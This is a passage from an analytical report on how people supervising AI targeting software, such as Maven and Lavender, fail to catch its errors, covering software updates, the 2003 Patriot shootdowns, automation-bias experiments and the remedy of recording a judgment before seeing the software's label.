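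The result is still discouraging for supervisors, because real programs usually make mistakes both where a simple rule predicts them and where it doesn't. Maven reportedly did much worse in snow, but its overall accuracy was low enough that it must have failed often in good weather too. Supervisors could learn to distrust it in snow and still not know which of its other nominations were wrong.

The game's conditions were also favourable. Players got a result after every round, and the researchers excluded the worst-performing quarter of the 25 people in each group to remove those who weren't trying. This probably also removed some slow learners who were trying. But the players were online workers with a few minutes' experience, and military analysts could do better with weeks of practice. There seems to be little evidence either way. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a human-factors paper published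 in July, notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI errors.

An army that already knows where a program fails can tell its supervisors. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) reports three experiments in which people saw descriptions of how a program performed on particular kinds of cases. The descriptions could help person and program perform better together, but the benefit depended on how obvious the failures already were and on whether people could correct an answer once they knew it was wrong. For example, an analyst warned that a program fails in snow can correct its nominations if he or she can recognise a snow-covered launcher, but otherwise can only hold them back.

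### How a better program can make the team worse

A contractor may update the software after supervisors have learned the boundary. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied the effect of such an update in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, using the same game. Players started with a version of Marvin that was right 80 percent of the time. Halfway through 150 rounds, the researchers replaced it with one that was right 85 percent of the time. If the new version made errors only where the old one had, players earned more than they would have without an update. If it made errors in new places, they earned less than players who had kept the old version, because they had to learn the boundary again.

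In a hypothetical case, a supervisor has learned to double-check the program's nominations of vehicles in snow and catches 80 percent of the mistakes there, but trusts the program in dust.

| Out of 1,000 nominations | Old program | New program |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong nominations in snow | 100 | 20 |
| Wrong nominations in dust | 0 | 50 |
| Wrong nominations the supervisor catches | 80 | 16 |
| Wrong nominations the supervisor approves | 20 | 54 |

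The new program makes 30 fewer mistakes, but the supervisor approves 34 more mistakes than before. A contractor who tested only the program would report an improvement and miss the increase in approved mistakes.

Bansal and colleagues measure this risk with a compatibility score, the share of the old program's right answers that the new one also gets right. They trained pairs of programs to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital. In all six comparisons, the newer program scored better overall but kept only 40 to 76 percent of the older one's right answers. These figures probably exaggerate the problem for mature software, because the older programs learned from 200 examples and the newer ones from 5,000, a much bigger jump than in most updates.

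Developers can reduce the problem by adding a penalty for new errors when they train the update. Bansal and colleagues found that they could often make an update somewhat more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but that high compatibility could reduce accuracy a lot. For targeting, some loss of compatibility may be acceptable if the new program is much better and supervisors have time to retrain. The contractor can help by handing over the new errors found in testing, which supervisors could use in their next exercise.

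Wood and Rebera hope operators can get to know an opaque system, but frequent retraining makes that hard, and it also limits what supervisors can learn from practice. If each supervisor needed five hours of practice per update, fifty supervisors would need 250 hours in total. An army could spare that time every month, though perhaps not in the middle of an offensive, when it is also most likely to want the newest version.

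### The Patriot crews

The 2003 Patriot shootdowns are a military test of what training can do. Afterwards, John Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Army air defence, led the Army's effort to make its operators more vigilant. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. Crews had come to rely on the automatic mode. Hawley (2017) recounts in *Patriot Wars* that the Army had encouraged crews to trust the system without question, and that its own board of inquiry criticised training that emphasised "rote drills" over critical thinking.

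The first victim was the British Tornado, which the system had classified as a radar-homing missile. Commanders then kept the automatic mode on but put the launchers on standby, so that people could take a second look before anything fired. Later, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor's own seeker found the American F/A-18.

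Practice at telling aircraft from missiles might have helped with the Tornado. It would have helped much less with the F/A-18, because the officer misjudged what the machine would do when he gave an ordinary order. He either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. Someone supervising target nominations could make a similar mistake, for example by approving a target for further study when the software treats the approval as permission to strike. Exercises should therefore cover what the software does after each click as well as what it shows on the screen.

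The Army later added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. Hawley calls this an improvement but says training times barely increased and crews still changed jobs before they became really proficient. In tests of new software, similar incidents kept happening, particularly when operators met situations they hadn't trained for. He gives no rates, so the incidents may have become less common, and the Army may have made further changes since 2017.

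Hawley's account supports the objection that exercises contain only errors somebody foresaw. But he thinks specialists are very good at predicting what kinds of error will occur, even though they are poor at predicting when or how often. In 1992 he had written a paper warning about automated air defence, and an investigator of the 2003 incidents told him that it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". If Hawley is right, the Army's failure in 2003 was mostly that it didn't train for errors it could have expected.

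Training can't make up for every fault in the equipment. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that choices by procurement officials and contractors were central to how software contributed to the Patriot and Vincennes accidents, without denying that people also made mistakes. Pilots are among the most thoroughly trained users of automation, yet *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, concludes that the design of their interfaces still contributes to their relying too heavily on the machine.

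### Which targets suit practice

Practice is most likely to work for military vehicles and equipment. An army can park its own launchers, crane lorries and decoys in a field, film them from above in different weather, and run the current program on the video. Because the army knows what every object is, it can pick out the program's real mistakes instead of relying on ones an instructor imagined. After an update, it can run the new program on the same video and see what has changed.

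The enemy will adapt, so a supervisor who has practised on old decoys may do badly on new ones. Exercises would regularly need new material from the front, such as footage of decoys that troops later found and inspected.

Buildings are a mixed case. Satellite pictures, public maps and local records can establish what many buildings are used for, so staff could assemble a practice set of nominations with outdated labels, including the school in Minab. Supervisors could learn to check the date of the latest picture and look for a wall separating a building from the base next door. But the practice would help in real work only if their screens showed a recent picture.

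Cases with known answers are much harder to find for people nominated as militants. An army can't stage a city's phone calls the way it can park lorries in a field. It may know the truth about senior commanders, prisoners, and civilians whose deaths caused an outcry, but these cases tend to be clearer than those of the junior suspects who make up most of a long list. Suppose supervisors catch 80 percent of the wrong nominations in clear cases and 30 percent in unclear ones. If nine in ten practice cases are clear, they will catch 75 percent of the mistakes in training. If only half the real cases are clear, they will catch 55 percent at work, and their commanders will greatly overestimate their skill.

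An army could partly correct this by inserting the files of people it has good reason to believe are civilians, such as ambulance drivers whose employers can vouch for them, as long as the software had scored those people as usual. Supervisors might learn that frequent calls from militants are weak evidence against someone who collects the wounded, but they couldn't learn to recognise a civilian whose file looks exactly like a militant's, however many such files they saw.

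An exercise would be worth running even then, because the army would learn how often its supervisors can tell wrong nominations from right ones. If well-trained people reject wrong nominations no more often than right ones, the army would need better information before it could honestly say that a person had verified the target.

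## Whether an impression formed after seeing the nomination is the supervisor's own

Even a supervisor who can recognise a missile launcher usually reads the software's label before looking closely at the picture. After reading "launcher", they may mistake the jib of a crane lorry for a launch tube and approve the nomination, sincerely believing they identified the target themselves. The army then has two approvals on file, but both rest on the software's identification.

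We can test whether an impression is the supervisor's own by imagining the same picture with a different label. A supervisor who would have seen a crane if the label had been "crane" was responding to the label rather than judging the target.

### How a label influences the person who reads it

One mechanism is anchoring, in which people who start from a suggested answer tend to adjust away from it too little, even when they know the suggestion is worthless. In one experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked them what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The typical estimate was 25 percent among those who had seen the wheel stop at 10, and 45 percent among those who had seen it stop at 65.

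Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine more than its accuracy or the other evidence warrants. People may do this to save effort or because they trust the machine too much. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 flight-simulator study in which a checklist called for pilots to shut down the wrong engine during a fire. When the checklist was automated, 75 percent of the pilots followed it, although the cockpit instruments contradicted it. With a traditional checklist, 25 percent made the same mistake.

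Jovchevski and colleagues call the bias "weak" when people don't look at the contrary evidence, as when a supervisor never opens the image. They call it "strong" when people look at the evidence and follow the machine anyway, as when a supervisor notices the crane but decides that the software must be right.

In both cases the person must have had usable evidence against the machine. Jovchevski and colleagues therefore say that if the officers who reviewed Lavender's names had no reasonable time to check them, the resulting errors were a wrongful use of the system rather than automation bias. The blame would then shift towards whoever set the pace.

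### Why agreement can add so little

Suppose the software makes 1,000 nominations, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. A supervisor who couldn't see the software's label would approve 90 percent of the right ones and 30 percent of the wrong ones. Now suppose the same supervisor sees the label and defers to it in 60 percent of the cases they would otherwise have rejected.

| Supervisor | Right nominations approved, of 900 | Wrong nominations approved, of 100 | Approvals that are wrong |
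|---|---|---|---|
| Judges without the label | 810 | 30 | 3.6% |
| Gives way in 60% of disagreements | 864 | 72 | 7.7% |
| Approves everything | 900 | 100 | 10% |

The supervisor has the same eyesight and training in the first two rows. But when they see the label, they approve some wrong nominations only because the software made them, so their errors correlate with the software's. A commander who treated the approval as an independent second opinion would expect 3.6 percent of the approved targets to be wrong, when the real share is more than twice that.

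Deferring to the software can still be reasonable. Without the label, this supervisor would doubt 160 nominations, 90 of which are right. The software is therefore correct in 56 percent of these disagreements, so a supervisor who wants to be right as often as possible should defer to it. But the army then loses a useful warning, since 44 percent of the doubted nominations are wrong.

### The West Point experiment

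The most direct military evidence is in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. The cadets had to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or an enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. They practised on five aircraft with immediate feedback and then judged ten more, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some features hidden. In most rounds they then received advice described as coming from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. Chance determined whether the advice was correct.

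The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public, aged 25 or younger and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022. The paper gives two sets of figures for how often people changed their answers and doesn't explain the difference. Its tables give 14 percent for the cadets and 23 percent for the public, while its text gives 6.5 and 11.6 percent. In both sets, the cadets changed their answers about three-fifths as often as the public.

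On the easier aircraft, where people could check the advice against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, and the public in 9.0 percent. These rates are low partly because the total seems to include trials where the algorithm was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated that the cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent. Those figures still include people who had already chosen the wrong answer and so had nothing to change.

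Kahn and colleagues also report what they call algorithm aversion, with both groups rejecting correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. That figure is probably misleading, because it seems to include cadets who already had the right answer and kept it. The cadets had 516 trials, and the advice should have been right in about half of them. The 229 reported rejections would mean that they rejected correct advice nearly nine times in ten, which is far too often for people who were good at the task.

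The cadets also changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the survey said the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", compared with 4.6 percent when it said testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was an algorithm or a person made almost no difference. The advisers described as tested were no more accurate than the others, so the description changed more answers without the advice being any better, although it is sensible to give more weight to a system that has been tested. A contractor's claim that its software is thoroughly tested could have the same effect on a supervisor.

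Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may have helped the cadets, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. A simpler explanation for at least part of the gap is that the cadets were better at recognising the aircraft. They were right in 77 percent of the practice rounds, while the public were right in 52 percent, which is close to chance. People who are guessing have little to lose by taking advice. The adjusted comparison allows for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill. Knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice in that comparison.

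The cadets were students, not experienced targeteers, and they earned a few bonus points for completing a 12-minute survey. Fewer than half of those invited took part. None of them was under fire or had already reviewed hundreds of names that day. The experiment also tested only errors from following bad advice, not the errors people make because a machine gave no warning.

The biggest difference from real supervision is that the cadets committed to an answer before they saw any advice, while a supervisor normally sees the nomination first. The cadets' low rate of following wrong advice is therefore weak evidence about a supervisor who has never formed a view without the label.

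### Earlier experiments with advice

The public sample came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least background in AI changed their answers on an algorithm's advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those with somewhat more background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think the second group knows enough to be impressed by AI but too little to recognise its limits. However, they counted every change of answer, whether or not the advice was right, so the people with the most background may have been better at spotting bad advice or may just have ignored more of all advice.

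People deferred far more often in the experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants saw eight images in about five seconds, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They could then change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile in the simulation.

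When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification 58 percent of the time in the first experiment and 67 percent in the second. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72 to 54 percent and from 65 to 41 percent. When the robot agreed, they nearly always kept their answer and became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale. They took its agreement as confirmation, although it was random and so gave no evidence that they were right.

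These rates cover only disagreements, while the West Point rates cover all advice, so the two are not directly comparable. Because the correctness of the West Point advice was random, the advice should have contradicted people about half the time. If almost nobody abandoned an answer that the advice supported, doubling the West Point rates gives a rough comparison.

| Experiment | Participants | Gave way when the advice disagreed |
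|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets | About 13% or 28%, depending on which of the paper's rates is correct |
| Kahn and colleagues | 702 members of the public | About 23% or 46% |
| Holbrook and colleagues, first experiment | 135 people, from a university | 58% |
| Holbrook and colleagues, second experiment | 423 people, online | 67% |

The difference probably comes largely from how much evidence people had of their own. The cadets had practised with feedback and could usually see at least some of the features they needed. Holbrook and colleagues' participants had only a memory of a briefly shown symbol, and never learned whether they or the robot had been right. Those who deferred to the robot had also been less confident to begin with. A supervisor looking at a dot and a score is much like these participants, while one with a sharp picture of a vehicle is closer to the cadets.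 Neither of Holbrook and colleagues' samples was military, and they warn that their task doesn't resemble real targeting.

In another study, many people with military training still changed their choices after hearing a recommendation. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 American cadets work with a robot or human adviser for three months. The cadets then faced a dilemma with five options for trading soldiers' lives against civilians'. After they recorded a choice, the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, and 30 cadets changed their answer. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed again.

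A dilemma like this has no agreed right answer, so changing one's mind isn't necessarily an error. Some cadets may also have assumed that being asked again meant they should give a new answer, which the study couldn't test because no group answered twice without advice. But the result is a warning for supervisors who have to weigh civilian harm, since the last recommendation they heard may influence them more than they realise.

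The robot moved 49 percent of these cadets and the human adviser 48 percent. Together with the West Point result, this suggests that much of what looks like automation bias is ordinary deference to an adviser. If so, having an analyst rather than a screen present the nomination won't make the supervisor more independent. However, Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment by Klingbeil and others with a different result. Players had to decide whether to trust a partner. Among those who had judged the partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6 percent cooperated without advice, but 44 percent did so when an AI encouraged it. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

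The kind of output people see may matter more than whether a machine produced it. In 2007 Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman gave 18 people a simulated targeting task with software that was sometimes wrong. When the software was usually reliable, its mistakes did more damage if it recommended a decision than if it only organised the information. A nomination is a recommendation, which is a reason to show supervisors the evidence before the conclusion. Reliable software can also make the problem worse. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

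### Whether expertise protects people

Experts' greater knowledge can help them reject a wrong label, but they still follow some wrong advice. Jovchevski and colleagues report a study by Dratsch and others in which wrong AI suggestions made radiologists of every experience level less accurate at reading mammograms. The less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow the suggestions. In a 1998 study of pilots, however, experienced pilots were more likely to miss problems that the automation had failed to report. CSET warns that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable users to make obvious mistakes.

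A study of pathologists by Rosbach and others found that experts sometimes abandon an assessment they have already made after seeing an AI's. Twenty-eight specialists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, both alone and with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, they replaced their own assessment with the AI's, which improved the estimate 29 times and made it worse 38 times. Time pressure didn't make the harmful changes more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

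The harmful changes made up about 7 percent of the assisted estimates, so the specialists mostly kept their correct judgments. That is encouraging for supervisors who identify vehicles, but much less so for those who decide from phone records whether someone is a militant.

### Recording a judgment before seeing the machine's

The obvious remedy is to have supervisors record their own judgment before the software shows them its label. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EU institutions' data protection authority (EDPS), suggests this for tasks that aren't time-sensitive. It says some AI-assisted radiology already works this way, and that the delay can help reduce automation bias.

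The experiments on advice only partly support this. The cadets, the public and Holbrook and colleagues' participants all answered first, and many still deferred to the advice. No group saw the advice first, so these experiments can't show how much worse people would have done that way. Answering first makes people look at the evidence, which should help against the weak form of the bias, but they can still see the label afterwards and decide that the software must be right. Holbrook and colleagues also propose having people deliberate before they see the advice, or giving advice only on request. They cite a study in which measures of this kind reduced overtrust, though it was about planning healthy meals.

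A better reason to record the first judgment is that the army can use it even if the supervisor later changes their mind. In the example of 1,000 nominations, the supervisor gives way 96 times, and 42 of those nominations are wrong. If the army kept only the final answers, it couldn't tell these cases from other approvals. Keeping both would let it recheck the 96, about a tenth of the approved list, before anyone attacked. That could catch more than half of the 72 wrong approvals.

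The record would also help to explain high rates of agreement. An audit of Viogén, a Spanish program that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 percent of cases, according to EDPS. The officers may have independently reached the same conclusions, or they may have hardly checked the recommendations. Comparing the program's answers with answers the officers recorded beforehand would show which happened.

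A second reviewer needs the same protection. EDPS distinguishes reviewers who work one after another from reviewers who judge in parallel without knowing each other's answers. Judging in parallel keeps one reviewer's approval from also anchoring the other. But if both have seen the software's label, it can still mislead them in the same way.

Judging first takes time, but the delay could do little harm when targets won't move. An extra minute for each of Lavender's 37,000 names would have come to about 617 hours, or a little over 12 hours each for fifty people. Kahn and colleagues think the reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. If so, the extra minute would have added proportionally less to the work. The delay is much harder to justify for a launcher that is about to drive away. Supervisors may also stick to their first answer when the software is right. In the example,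 a supervisor who never changed their answer would reject 90 real targets.

Hiding the label is difficult when the software has also chosen what the supervisor looks at. A supervisor who knows that everything on the list is a nomination, and that nine in ten nominations are right, can guess the hidden label. The software may also have centred the image on a suspicious object, such as a crane, and left out the building site that would explain it.

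An army could disguise the nominations by mixing in pictures of vehicles that the software hadn't nominated, and by asking "What is this?" instead of "Is this a launcher?" Mixing in one ordinary lorry for every nomination would double the work, and the extra lorries would need the same safeguard as fake nominations inserted for training. Disguising only a random sample of nominations would take less work. Some supervisors would see a picture with the label and others the same picture without it, and the difference in their answers would show how much the label influenced them.

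Hiding the score does less to make a supervisor's judgment independent when the people nominated are suspected militants. The software or an analyst has already selected the calls and contacts in the file, so a supervisor who reads only the file may reach the software's conclusion without seeing the score. An independent judgment would have to start from a wider record that included the person's ordinary calls, or from information the software never had, such as what the child-welfare screeners learned by hearing the caller themselves.

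Judging first also doesn't help when the supervisor and the software rely on the same bad information. In Minab, for example, a supervisor who read the outdated database entry before seeing Maven's recommendation would still have had good reason to think the school was a military building.
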